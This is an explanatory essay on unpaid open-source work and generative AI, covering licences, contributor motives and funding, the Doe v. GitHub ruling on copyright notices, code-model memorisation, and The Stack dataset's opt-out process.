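# Generative AI and Unpaid Open-Source Work: Credit, Payment and the Software Commons

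## How open-source software is made, licensed and rewarded, and how AI models use it

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share under the terms of a licence. Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as Python or C. Most commercial vendors keep this text private and sell only the binary version, machine instructions that people can hardly read. Open-source developers publish their source code, normally free of charge. The Linux operating system and the Apache web server were developed this way, and most commercial software now contains open-source parts.

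In the early 2020s companies began training language models on this published code and selling access to the models, which write code on request. Many of the people who wrote the original code were not paid for it. Some of them object that the companies give them neither credit nor money, and that this practice weakens people's reasons for publishing code.

### How a project works

Developers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder of code with a record of every change, on a hosting site. The largest is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues, 2022) reported that it had over 80 million users. One or more maintainers run the project, reviewing changes and publishing releases. Contributors send in code, bug reports or documentation. To change the code, a contributor edits a copy and opens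 a pull request, which shows the maintainers which lines would differ. A maintainer reads it, often asks for corrections, and then merges or rejects it.

The division between proposing changes and deciding on them is older than GitHub. In the mid-1990s, Brian Behlendorf and six other developers set up a mailing list to collect fixes for the web server software they all used, and the result became Apache. Many people could suggest changes, but only a smaller group could make them, according to Lerner and Tirole's *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000), one of the first economic studies of open source. Anyone who dislikes the group's decisions may "fork" the project by taking the code and developing a rival version.

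Developers publish reusable components as packages, on registries such as npm for the JavaScript language. Installing one package also installs the packages it depends on, and the ones those depend on, so a modest web application can contain the work of hundreds of strangers. Most published code is never used by other projects in this way. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, counted about 125 million GitHub repositories, of which 10.32 million have ever received a star, the site's bookmark. They found only 392,828 projects that any other project depends on.

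### What the licences require

Copyright covers code from the moment somebody writes it. Without a licence, other people may read published code but have no general right to copy it. An open-source licence grants that right, with conditions.

Permissive licences attach very few conditions. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, change and sell the code, even inside a closed product, provided that the copyright notice (a line with the author's name and usually a year) and the licence text stay with every copy or substantial portion. Copyleft licences add a share-alike rule. Under the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), whoever distributes a program built on GPL code must make the source code available and license the whole program under the same terms. The GPL, from Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation, grew out of a dispute over the Unix operating system. Programmers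 had shared Unix informally through the 1970s, and in the early 1980s AT&T began to enforce its claimed rights in it. Lerner and Tirole point out that the GPL's share-alike rule also covers separately written code once somebody has mixed it with GPL code. A firm that modifies GPL code and keeps the result in-house does not have to share it.

Suppose a company copies a substantial date-handling routine into a product it sells. If the routine is under the MIT licence, the company has to include a notice, typically in a text file that few customers open. If it is under the GPL, the company has to offer customers the source code of the whole combined program, and any customer may then pass that code on for free. The company doesn't owe the author any money in either case.

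Attribution, the one condition that both families of licence share, requires the author's name and the notices to stay with the code. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Miller, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, lists attribution among the most common conditions in open-source licences. The opinion rejected one attempt to enforce attribution against an AI tool.

### Why people contribute without a wage

Lerner and Tirole set out to explain why thousands of skilled programmers would give their work away, often to large corporations. Altruism did not satisfy them, since programmers are presumably no kinder than people in other industries. They proposed ordinary self-interest spread over time. A programmer joins a project if the net benefit is positive, and

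net benefit = (immediate benefit − immediate cost) + delayed benefit.

Programmers who work on open-source software may benefit immediately from a wage or a repaired tool. Apache's founders, for example, ran web servers and needed their software to work. The immediate drawback is that the project takes time from other work, though this matters less when the project is enjoyable. The delayed benefit is reputation, which brings respect from other programmers, job offers and access to investors. Lerner and Tirole group these rewards under "signalling", because published code is a signal of ability. The incentive to signal is stronger when the work is more visible, when effort has more effect on the result, and when the result reveals more about talent. Open-source code provides a strong incentive because employers can inspect each person's contribution, which nobody outside a firm can do with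 closed code.

All of this depends on crediting contributors by name. Apache's website credited every contributor, even those who had only pointed out a problem. Lerner and Tirole quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who counted quietly removing someone's name from a project among "the ultimate crimes" in open-source culture.

They gave less weight to enjoyment, because programmers in a company can have fun too. Contributors, however, rank it near the top. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) surveyed 242 of them in the summer of 2020 for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*. Learning ranked first, with 93% agreeing that they contribute to improve their skills, and agreement with the statements about fun averaged 91%. About 67% named career opportunities, and only 28% named pay. Motives also change with time. When asked to explain in their own words, 29.0% said they had started because they needed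 the software, and 21.7% gave that as a reason for continuing. Fun rose from 9.2% as a reason for starting to 18.9% as a reason for continuing, and reciprocity, the wish to give back to projects one uses, rose from 12.9% to 18.0%.

Surveys are an imperfect guide to motives because people can easily profess noble or pleasant ones. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of open-source and similar projects, separating what contributors say they intend from how much work they do. Intrinsic motives (enjoyment, belonging, altruism) correlated at 0.49 with the intention to continue but only 0.21 with effort, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For extrinsic motives (reputation, career, money), the figures were 0.32 and 0.28. One plausible reason is that employers set aside hours for the work, while volunteers have to find the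 time themselves. The gap is statistically fragile, since leaving out a single sample with an unusually high correlation makes it non-significant. Still, it is a reason to read surveys like that of Gerosa and colleagues more as evidence of how contributors see themselves than as a forecast of who will contribute.

Two other results from the review bear on AI. The wish for reputation correlated with effort at 0.35 on platforms that display points, ranks or badges and at zero on those that don't, though only three samples fall in the second group. This fits the signalling theory well and suggests that credit helps keep some people working. Omidmand and Nosratabadi also found no sign that paying volunteers spoils their enjoyment, a long-standing worry among economists. People who were paid or valued money reported slightly more enjoyment. However, the data compare different people at one moment,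 so they cannot rule out that a particular volunteer would enjoy the work less once paid.

### How much of the work firms pay for

Only some open-source developers are volunteers. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) traces changes in version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to 227 known employers, with Intel first at 11.1%. Developers with no employer wrote 3.9% of the changes, and Corbet could not determine whether the developers of another 9.8% had an employer. Even if volunteers wrote all of that 9.8%, the unpaid share would be under 14%.

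The kernel is an extreme case because hardware makers need it to support their products. Surveys of open source more broadly find far more unpaid people. Of the respondents to Gerosa and colleagues, 61.4% were wholly unpaid, 6.6% were wholly paid, and the rest were partly paid. In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024), 38% of those on GitHub projects who answered the question said they received a salary for the work. These surveys report shares of people, whereas Corbet counts changes. Paid developers tend to put in more hours, so both results can be right. Some researchers have tried to estimate paid work from the time of day at which code arrives. This method is doubtful because volunteers also mostly contributed between nine and five in a study of five company-founded projects, cited in *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024).

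Firms' total spending on open source is harder to estimate. Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, put it at about $7.7 billion a year, extrapolating from a survey of 501 organisations. The survey was sent to the mailing lists of GitHub and the Linux Foundation, an industry body, so it probably reached the more committed firms. About 86% of the investment was the labour of employees and contractors. Of the cash that respondents paid out, 4% went directly to maintainers. Firms therefore mostly fund their own people's work on projects the firms care about, and someone who maintains a small, widely used package alone may receive nothing.

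### What the code cost and what it is worth

Free software has no price, so economists cannot value it by multiplying price by sales. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou instead estimated what it would cost to replace the software.

The three economists began with the most widely used packages and counted the lines of code in each. They used COCOMO II, a standard engineering model, to convert lines of code into hours of labour, then used wages to convert the hours into money. The wage data came from the 30 countries with the most GitHub users, according to heise's *Harvard study*, a news report on the paper. Writing all the packages again once would cost $4.15 billion. To estimate their value to users, the economists multiplied each package's cost by the number of firms that use it, drawing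 on one dataset of code inside companies' products and another of code on their websites. The result was $8.8 trillion, the cost if every firm had to write its own copy of every package it uses. This is about 2,100 times the first figure, and the ratio is in effect the average number of firms per package, weighted by cost.

Both figures are too low because they omit operating systems. Counting lines of code also ignores maintenance and non-technical labour, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes, and maintenance is much of what volunteers do. The estimate for users also varies widely with the assumptions. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

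Chad Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, raised a more basic objection. If open source vanished, somebody would write each package once and sell it to other firms, so thousands of firms would not each have to rewrite it. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, found that an appendix to the working paper calculates this case and arrives at $177 million. The objection seems right on this point. The $8.8 trillion measures an expense that nobody would incur, and treating it as a sum that users or AI companies owe to contributors would be a mistake. The $4.15 billion comes closer to what developers put in.

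The estimates also show how few people did the work. About 5% of the developers account for 96% of the value to users.

### How a code-generation model uses public code

To train an AI model on open-source code, a company first downloads public repositories in bulk. GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that GitHub built with the AI company OpenAI, was trained on billions of lines of code, including "all available public GitHub repositories", according to the programmers who sued over it.

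Training comes next. Software cuts the code into tokens, which are short fragments such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. The model receives a stretch of code and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares this guess with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make that token more likely. Over the whole collection, it seeks the weights that minimise

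− Σ log p(token t | all the tokens before it),

a quantity that is small when the model gave high probability to what programmers actually wrote. Companies then usually train the model further, for instance on programming tasks whose results a computer can check. What remains at the end is the weights. They contain no index of files or authors, so nobody can look up whose code shaped a given answer.

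To generate code, the model takes the user's prompt, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Most of the output matches no single source, but the model sometimes reproduces a long passage word for word. This is more likely when the passage occurred many times in the training data, or when the prompt repeats its distinctive opening. The programmers suing over Copilot gave examples of their own code coming back "essentially verbatim" without the notices. The notices go missing because they tend to sit at the top of a file or in a separate one, so they aren't part of the function a user asks for.

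Coding agents use open-source code in a second way, by installing packages. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands as it goes, and it can choose the packages itself. People call this "vibe coding" when the user just describes what they want and often reads neither the code nor the documentation. Koren and colleagues observe that the user may never learn which packages are in the product. The licence notice is more likely to be kept than when a model reproduces code verbatim, because an installed package normally includes it. But the project loses a human visitor who would have read the documentation, reported a bug or perhaps bought something, and some projects, such as the design toolkit Tailwind CSS, depend on those visits.

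### Which parts can run out

Critics often describe the effect of this as a tragedy of the commons. Whether the phrase fits depends on whether the good is rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and whether it is excludable, meaning its owner can keep people out. A public good is neither, like a lighthouse that any number of ships can steer by. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery in open water, is rival but hard to keep people out of.

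Open-source code is a public good because copying does not diminish it and its owners, by licensing it openly, give up most of their power to exclude others. A company that trains a model on the code therefore takes nothing away from other users. Maintainers' time and project servers are common-pool resources, because they are limited and maintainers can restrict access to them only by making the project less open. Anyone may open a pull request, and an hour that a maintainer spends on it is unavailable for other requests. AI-written submissions made this shortage acute at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Similarly, programs that collect training data from a project's website use bandwidth and computing power that human readers also need.

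Writers on AI do not always distinguish common-pool resources from public goods. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) defines common-pool resources as above and treats all online knowledge, including public software, as one such resource. Hoffmann and co-authors, according to heise, warn against "overuse" of open-source software. But files cannot be overused, and public goods fail when too few people produce or maintain them.

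The cause is free riding, which means enjoying a good without helping to provide it. Suppose several firms want the same bug fixed. The fix is worth v to each of them, and any of them could write it at a lower cost, c, but each would rather another firm did it. If all the firms reason alike, each writes the fix with some probability p, which in equilibrium leaves it indifferent between acting and waiting. With n firms, the chance that nobody acts is then (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is a quarter of the value, that chance is about 6% with two firms and 21% with ten, and it approaches 25% as the number grows, so adding firms does not make the fix more likely. Lerner and Tirole cite a fuller model by Johnson (1999), in which adding developers likewise need not raise the probability that a program gets written, because free riding grows with their number.

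Open source has always had free riders, and its licences allow them. It survived because enough people had private reasons to contribute anyway, which Lerner and Tirole and the later surveys describe. The underlying worry about AI is that it could weaken those reasons.

### Three claims in one complaint

The first claim is that contributors get no credit. The narrow version is about copied passages that reach the user without the author's copyright notice, a case for which the licence has definite terms. The broad version is that authors deserve acknowledgement whenever a model has learned from their work, even if the output copies no one. The licences were not written for that case, and it is hard to say what acknowledgement would look like when millions of authors contributed to each answer.

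The second is that contributors get no payment. Huang and Siddarth treat this as a question of obligation, because much of a model's value comes from shared material while the profits may go mostly to the company that trained it. The licences give contributors little help here, since they let anyone make money from the code without paying for it. Anyone making this claim has to argue that AI training falls outside the bargain contributors accepted, or that the bargain was unfair to begin with.

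The third claim is a prediction that the supply of shared code will shrink. Huang and Siddarth expect some people to ask a model instead of visiting the sites where others contribute, and some to stop publishing for fear of being replaced or going uncredited. Koren and colleagues add that maintainers lose the attention that used to reward them. But they also say the same tools make new software easier to write, which pushes supply up. Researchers would have to measure which effect is stronger, and the critics could be wrong about supply even if they are right about credit and payment.

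## The Copilot lawsuit: does the law require AI tools to credit programmers?

In November 2022 several programmers, each suing as "J. Doe", brought a proposed class action in a federal court in northern California against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences. They objected that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model it runs on, could pass that code to customers without the author's name or the licence.

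On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on one of the three claims still in the case. It held that an AI tool does not break the federal rule on copyright notices merely by writing code that resembles somebody's work and lacks the notice. The court did not decide whether the companies broke the open-source licences or whether they were entitled to train on the code.

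### What the programmers sued over

The programmers did not sue for copyright infringement, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, stressed when it opposed them. They probably had two practical reasons. An American author has to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few open-source developers do. The defendants would also have argued fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The programmers relied instead on section 1202 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires no registration and lets a court award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. In their first complaint, they assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output, counted each output as three violations, and calculated minimum damages of $9 billion.

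The programmers also made many other claims, most of which Judge Jon Tigar dismissed in May 2023. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists fraud, negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of GitHub's privacy policy among them. The programmers revised the complaint and brought back some of these claims, but Tigar rejected them again in January 2024. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are really about copying, so calling the copying negligence or unfair competition did not save them. After the second ruling, the complaint contained one claim under the DMCA and two for breach of contract.

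### Section 1202(b) and the identical copy

Section 1202(b) protects "copyright management information". Sookman (2024), a lawyer who follows AI litigation, explains that the term covers a work's title, author, owner and terms of use. For open-source code, that means the copyright notice and the licence text. A plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally removed or altered this information, or distributed copies knowing that somebody had removed it without permission. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. Deleting a notice therefore doesn't violate section 1202(b) when the deletion has nothing to do with infringement.

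Many trial courts have read an "identicality requirement" into the section, although the word "identical" does not appear in it. Sinatra (2024) defines this requirement as a rule that the work without the information must be identical to the original. The courts base it on the statute's definition, which covers information conveyed in connection with copies of a work. They reason that if the defendant's product differs from the original, it is a new work that never had a notice, so nobody has removed anything from it.

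Tigar applied this rule in January 2024 and dismissed the claim. The programmers had weakened it themselves by writing in their complaint that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modified one. They tried again, citing a study of memorisation in language models, but Tigar was unpersuaded because the study had found that Copilot rarely emits memorised code in ordinary use and does so mostly when a user feeds it long excerpts of the original. In June 2024 he dismissed the claim again but let the contract claims continue, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reported. Losing parties normally have to wait until a whole case ends before they appeal, but on 27 September 2024 Tigar certified this one question for an immediate appeal.

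### How often code models copy

How much copying researchers find depends on what they count as a match and how hard they try to provoke one.

In ordinary use, Copilot reproduces little code from its training data. In 2021 the GitHub engineer Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to users inside the company, for a post called *GitHub Copilot research recitation*. A program flagged overlaps with the training data, and Ziegler then removed by hand the repeats and the passages that any programmer might write the same way. That left 41 recitations, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool. Most of these passages appeared in more than a hundred files, so they were closer to standard code than to one programmer's original work. GitHub later reported a much higher rate, about 1% of suggestions, counting any match with the training data longer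 than roughly 150 characters.

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for "striking similarity", meaning code too close to existing code to have been written independently. This standard is meant to resemble a legal one. Even the best-performing models produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models failed to give the correct licence when they copied, and they did worst with copyleft code.

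Even at 1%, a programmer who accepts 50 suggestions a day would accept a match about every other day, and a coding agent that writes 300 functions for a new application would include about three. These figures are only illustrative, because the models in *LiCoEval* are several generations old and the rate may have changed.

Deliberate attempts to extract training data succeed far more often. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) selected training passages that looked vulnerable and recovered 47% of them from one code model. They also found that larger models memorised more. This partly supports the programmers' allegation that the chance of identical copies "is only increasing as the model scales", though a larger model trained on data with fewer duplicate files might memorise less.

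GitHub offers Copilot users two tools for dealing with suggestions that match public code. The duplicate filter compares a suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and Copilot withholds the suggestion if there is a match or near match. If a user switches the filter off, code referencing instead lists the repositories where the matching code appears and their licences.

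Both tools depend on an index of public GitHub repositories that the company refreshes every few months, so they miss code hosted elsewhere and code published since the last refresh. They also miss passages that the model has reworded enough to avoid a match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) showed that small changes to the style of a prompt could make Copilot produce memorised code with the filter on. Popular code exists in many copies, so the repository that code referencing finds may not belong to the author. Even when it finds the right one, the user still has to copy the notice into the product.

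The figures make it plausible that Copilot has at some point reproduced almost any widely copied piece of code, but unlikely that a particular programmer with a little-used repository can identify a customer who received an exact copy. A strict identicality rule would therefore defeat most claims of this kind.

### The arguments on appeal

For the programmers, Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025) argued in *Appellants' Opening Brief* that section 1202(b) does not require an identical copy. This reading is most convincing when the copying is deliberate. Someone who copies a photograph, crops out the signature and lightens the sky has removed the signature, even though the two pictures now differ. If any difference defeated the claim, a careful copier could avoid liability by making a small change. Language models make this problem worse because they can rename a variable or reorder two lines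 without effort from anyone.

The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and two other publishing groups filed a brief on the programmers' side in April 2025. Their stake in the case differs somewhat from the programmers'. Publishers sell licences, and when a text circulates without its copyright notice, readers can't tell from it whom to pay. Programmers who give code away lose reputation when their notices are removed, and on Lerner and Tirole's account that reputation was part of the reward for writing the code.

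The opposing groups feared that the programmers would gain a separate right to be credited. US copyright law gives authors no general right to be named. Congress granted one in 1990, but only for certain works of visual art, and in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) the Supreme Court refused to extend one to other works through trademark law. If section 1202(b) applied whenever a new work resembled an old one and lacked its notice, every author would have something close to that right, with a minimum of $2,500 for each breach. Chamber of Progress and CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) presented the industry's argument to the court. In *Doe v. Github* (2026), John Lee of CCIA, a trade association, summarised that argument as a warning that a targeted anti-piracy provision would become a broad copyright claim. Lee said this would threaten AI developers, as well as digital services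 and individual users who rework existing material.

The programmers answered that they wanted no such right. They were complaining about existing notices that had disappeared, not asking anyone to add names to new work. They could also have pointed to the knowledge requirement in the second half of the section, which should protect a parodist or a reviewer because leaving out a notice in their work doesn't help anybody infringe. The industry's fear was exaggerated but partly justified, because that protection is weaker in practice. What a defendant knew is hard to settle at the start of a case, and a small defendant facing $2,500 per copy might pay to end the suit.

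Others proposed applying section 1202(b) to a narrower class of copying. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work widely read, told the court that the section covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations. Under that test, a long function reproduced word for word might have qualified. In *Beyond Infringement*, a *Stanford Law Review* note, Bersh (2026) defended an identicality rule for language models.

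The three judges heard argument on 11 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026), they asked where to draw the legal line. Other reporters called the panel sceptical of the programmers.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Before considering the merits, the court had to decide whether the programmers had standing to sue. In US federal courts, plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury or face a substantial risk of one. GitHub and OpenAI argued that the mere possibility of similar code appearing somewhere did not qualify. *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, in which a New York judge dismissed a news site's claim in 2024, gave their argument some support. According to Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, the judge found the injury too abstract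 because the site did not connect it to any economic loss or distribution of its articles.

The programmers offered more support for their claim, giving near-verbatim examples of their own code and alleging that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies. The Ninth Circuit held that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. This part of the ruling may help later plaintiffs, who would not have to find a customer who had already received their code. Raw Story took the same issue to the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that argument was set for 18 March 2026.

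The court then considered what it called the "output" theory, that when Copilot reproduces a programmer's code without its notice, the companies have removed that notice. Judge Miller, writing for the panel, rejected the conclusion that they had removed it, because removing a notice requires starting with a copy that has one. The programmers themselves had described Copilot as a model that predicts the most likely continuation of a prompt. Miller reasoned that a model fitting that description creates new works, which never contained a notice to remove.

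The distinction resembles the one between tearing the title page out of a book and writing out a poem from memory without the poet's name. Writing out the poem may well infringe copyright if it is long enough and the copyist sells it, but nobody has removed a title page. The ruling is still uncomfortable, because in both cases the reader doesn't learn who wrote the work, and a company that built a machine to recite poems would know in advance that it usually left out the names.

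Tigar had certified the question of whether the section requires an identical copy, but the appeals court based its decision on the words "remove or alter." As CCIA reads the opinion, a plaintiff has to allege facts showing removal or alteration, and close similarity can serve as circumstantial evidence of it. A near-perfect match is therefore not enough by itself, though a claim can still succeed despite small differences. Suppose a company stored public functions, retrieved them on request and ran a script that deleted the comments at the top. Its output might look the same as Copilot's, but the script would have removed notices from existing copies.

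Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers. It may be a win for programmers who reuse code, but the programmers in this case wanted credit for their code and lost.

### The question the court did not reach

The programmers' second theory concerned the input, meaning the repositories that a company copies for training. Those repositories contain notices. If the company strips the notices from its copies, it has plainly removed information from existing works, and the reasoning that defeated the output theory would not apply.

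The court refused to consider this theory because the programmers had forfeited it by failing to raise it properly in time. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that they had not given sufficient notice that they wished to pursue it. The forfeiture binds only these plaintiffs, so the legal question remains open for future ones.

Future plaintiffs would still have a hard case to make. Much would depend on how each company prepared its data. Many files begin with a notice. A company that trained on whole files removed no notices at that stage, but one that cleaned its data by deleting repeated header text might have removed millions. Outsiders seldom know which happened until a court orders the company to disclose its records.

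Trial judges have ruled differently on such claims. In December 2025, Judge Stein in New York let the publisher Ziff Davis proceed with a claim of intentional removal against OpenAI (Sookman, 2025). A California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed notices from art used for training, but gave the artist a chance to amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

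The link to infringement is a further obstacle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, Chhabria (2025) first held that Meta's training was fair use, then reasoned that a company cannot intend to assist infringement if the use it means to assist is fair and the company believes it is fair. If other courts agree, the input theory will succeed only where the training is already unlawful, and it will add little beyond the larger damages.

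One day after the court published its opinion, Anthropic cited it to the judge in *Concord v. Anthropic*, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). In that case, music publishers accuse the company of removing copyright information from song lyrics. The programmers in the Copilot case had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing. They have 90 days, until 15 December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless a rehearing request or an extension gives them longer.

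### Is training on open-source code fair use?

No judge in *Doe v. GitHub* has had to decide whether copying the programmers' code for training was fair use, because the programmers never claimed copyright infringement. American courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the use and whether it transforms the original, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

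Trial judges have mostly sided with AI companies on training itself, but for different reasons. In June 2025 Judge Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was highly transformative and fair, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs could win by showing that a flood of machine-written books would dilute sales, a theory that is still unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the plaintiffs then asked for permission to appeal.

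The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, has ruled against Ross, a defunct start-up that copied material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. The court said that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. In *Concord*, a hearing on fair use was scheduled for 21 October 2026. Anthropic argues in that case that training is transformative and that a judge should assess it separately from the model's later output.

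Plaintiffs probably have a harder case with open-source code than with novels or lyrics. Code is functional, and the Supreme Court gave weight to this in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) when it held that Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines of Java interface code was fair. Market harm is also hard to show when the author gives the code away. The programmers' best reply is that their licences require something in return, namely credit and, under copyleft, shared source code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model-railway software, the Federal Circuit accepted that authors can have economic interests in such terms even when they charge no money. No court has yet applied that reasoning to AI training.

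### The contract claims

The two remaining claims don't depend on the meaning of "remove", and the lack of an infringement claim doesn't affect them. One is that the companies broke the open-source licences. The other is that GitHub sold the programmers' code, although its terms of service give it no right to sell what users upload.

The licence claim is harder to make if training on the code was fair use, because the companies then did not need the licence's permission and can say they never accepted its conditions. A programmer would have to show that the companies agreed to the licence in some other way, or base the claim on Copilot's output. Under the MIT licence, a function that Copilot reproduces nearly word for word might count as a "substantial portion" that has to carry the notice. That is much harder to argue for output that merely reflects what the model learned.

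GitHub has a separate defence in its terms of service. Anyone who uploads code lets the company store, display and analyse it on its servers, and GitHub can argue that training is a form of analysis. This argument helps OpenAI less, because OpenAI did not run the hosting service. It is also weak where someone other than the author uploaded the code, which is common in open source, because users can't grant GitHub rights that belong to someone else.

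The companies can answer the sale claim by saying that customers pay for a service that writes code, not for anyone's repository. This answer is fairly strong for most output but weaker when Copilot reproduces existing code.

Even if the programmers won their contract claim, they might receive little money. Contract damages normally put the injured party in the position they would have been in had the contract been kept, which here means having a name and a licence text in a file. A judge would struggle to put a dollar value on that, and no statute sets a $2,500 minimum for it. A court order to comply with the licence would address the complaint better. For instance, it could require Copilot to supply the notice with any passage it reproduces. GitHub's code referencing feature already does part of this for users who have it switched on.

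## The Stack: a training set that let developers opt out

The Copilot lawsuit has not settled whether a company needs programmers' permission to train a model on their code. In September 2022, Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing AI models and data, and ServiceNow, which sells business software, set up a research project called BigCode. Without waiting for a court ruling, BigCode gave programmers some control by publishing its training data, a huge collection of source code called The Stack, and letting them look up their own repositories and ask for their removal. According to the *BigCode Governance Card* (2023), the project also aimed to find ways to credit developers when a model produces a near-copy of their code.

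### How the project chose the code

Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) built the first version of The Stack by taking the names of 220.9 million repositories from a public record of GitHub activity and downloading the 137.4 million they could. They used the licence stated in GitHub's settings if there was one. Otherwise, a program searched the repository for licence files and guessed which licence each one contained. They found no licence for more than 80% of the repositories. Because they accepted only permissive licences, they kept 3.1 of the 29 terabytes of code in 30 popular programming languages, about a tenth.

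The team deliberately left out copyleft code, whose supporters had argued most forcefully that a model trained on it, and whatever the model writes, must follow the code's licence. But the team at first mistook three weaker copyleft licences for permissive ones, and removed those files later. It also accepted any file that appeared in at least one permissively licensed repository, so a GPL file that someone had wrongly copied into an MIT project could end up in the dataset.

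Leaving out so much code made the models worse. The team trained one small model on all the Python code and another on only the permissively licensed part, then tested both on 164 programming problems. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the model trained on all the code solved 45.5% of the problems, and the one trained on permissively licensed code solved 36.0%. The latter still did about as well as an OpenAI Codex model of similar size. Both of the team's models had only 350 million weights, so the gap might be quite different for large models.

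Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) relaxed the rule in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. The second version of the dataset includes files for which the software found no licence. It still excludes copyleft code, partly because the team was unsure what that community wanted and partly because there was little of it. Oddly, this means BigCode used code from authors who had given no permission while excluding code from authors who had given conditional permission. Copyleft authors had objected loudly as a group, but no one spoke for people who had never chosen a licence.

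Hugging Face's own code research team made the current version, which dates from 2026. It keeps the second version's licence rule and, according to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, covers 224 million repositories.

| Version | Published | Code collected up to | Full collection | Files with no licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 2022 | 6.4 TB | left out |
| 2 | 2024 | 2023 | 67.5 TB | included |
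| 3 | 2026 | August 2025 | 113.7 TB | included |

The figure for version 1 is larger than the original 3.1 terabytes because BigCode later added more languages.

Hugging Face tells users of the dataset to follow each file's original licence, including any attribution clause, and lists each file's repository and detected licences to help them do so. But to protect privacy, software replaces the names and email addresses it finds in the training version with placeholders. A copyright notice is mostly a name, so unless the software skips these notices, it removes some of the credit that the licences require.

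### Asking to leave

To opt out, a developer starts at a web page called "Am I in The Stack?", which shows whether the dataset contains their code. A link there drafts a removal request on GitHub, according to The Turing Way, a handbook for data researchers. The developer chooses which repositories to withdraw and can also include their commits (recorded changes to code) and bug reports. The chosen data is then queued for removal from all future versions. Hugging Face now removes the repositories before each minor update.

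Few people have asked for their code to be left out of The Stack. BigCode began publicising the option in December 2022. Before training its second family of models, StarCoder2, it announced the plan on the social network X and gave developers until 20 November 2023 to opt out. Lozhkov and colleagues then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These contained 22,066 files, or roughly one file in 30,000. A scan for malicious software removed more than twice as many files. Requests have continued since, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* lists 1,664 in the project's opt-out repository, about one for every 48,000 of GitHub's users in 2022.

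The procedure also misses some material. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's first large model, acknowledges that a request applies to individual repositories and that copies in other people's repositories are hard to remove. Popular open-source code is especially likely to be copied. Lozhkov and colleagues did not apply opt-outs to the documentation they collected from project websites, so a developer could withdraw a package and still have its manual in the training data.

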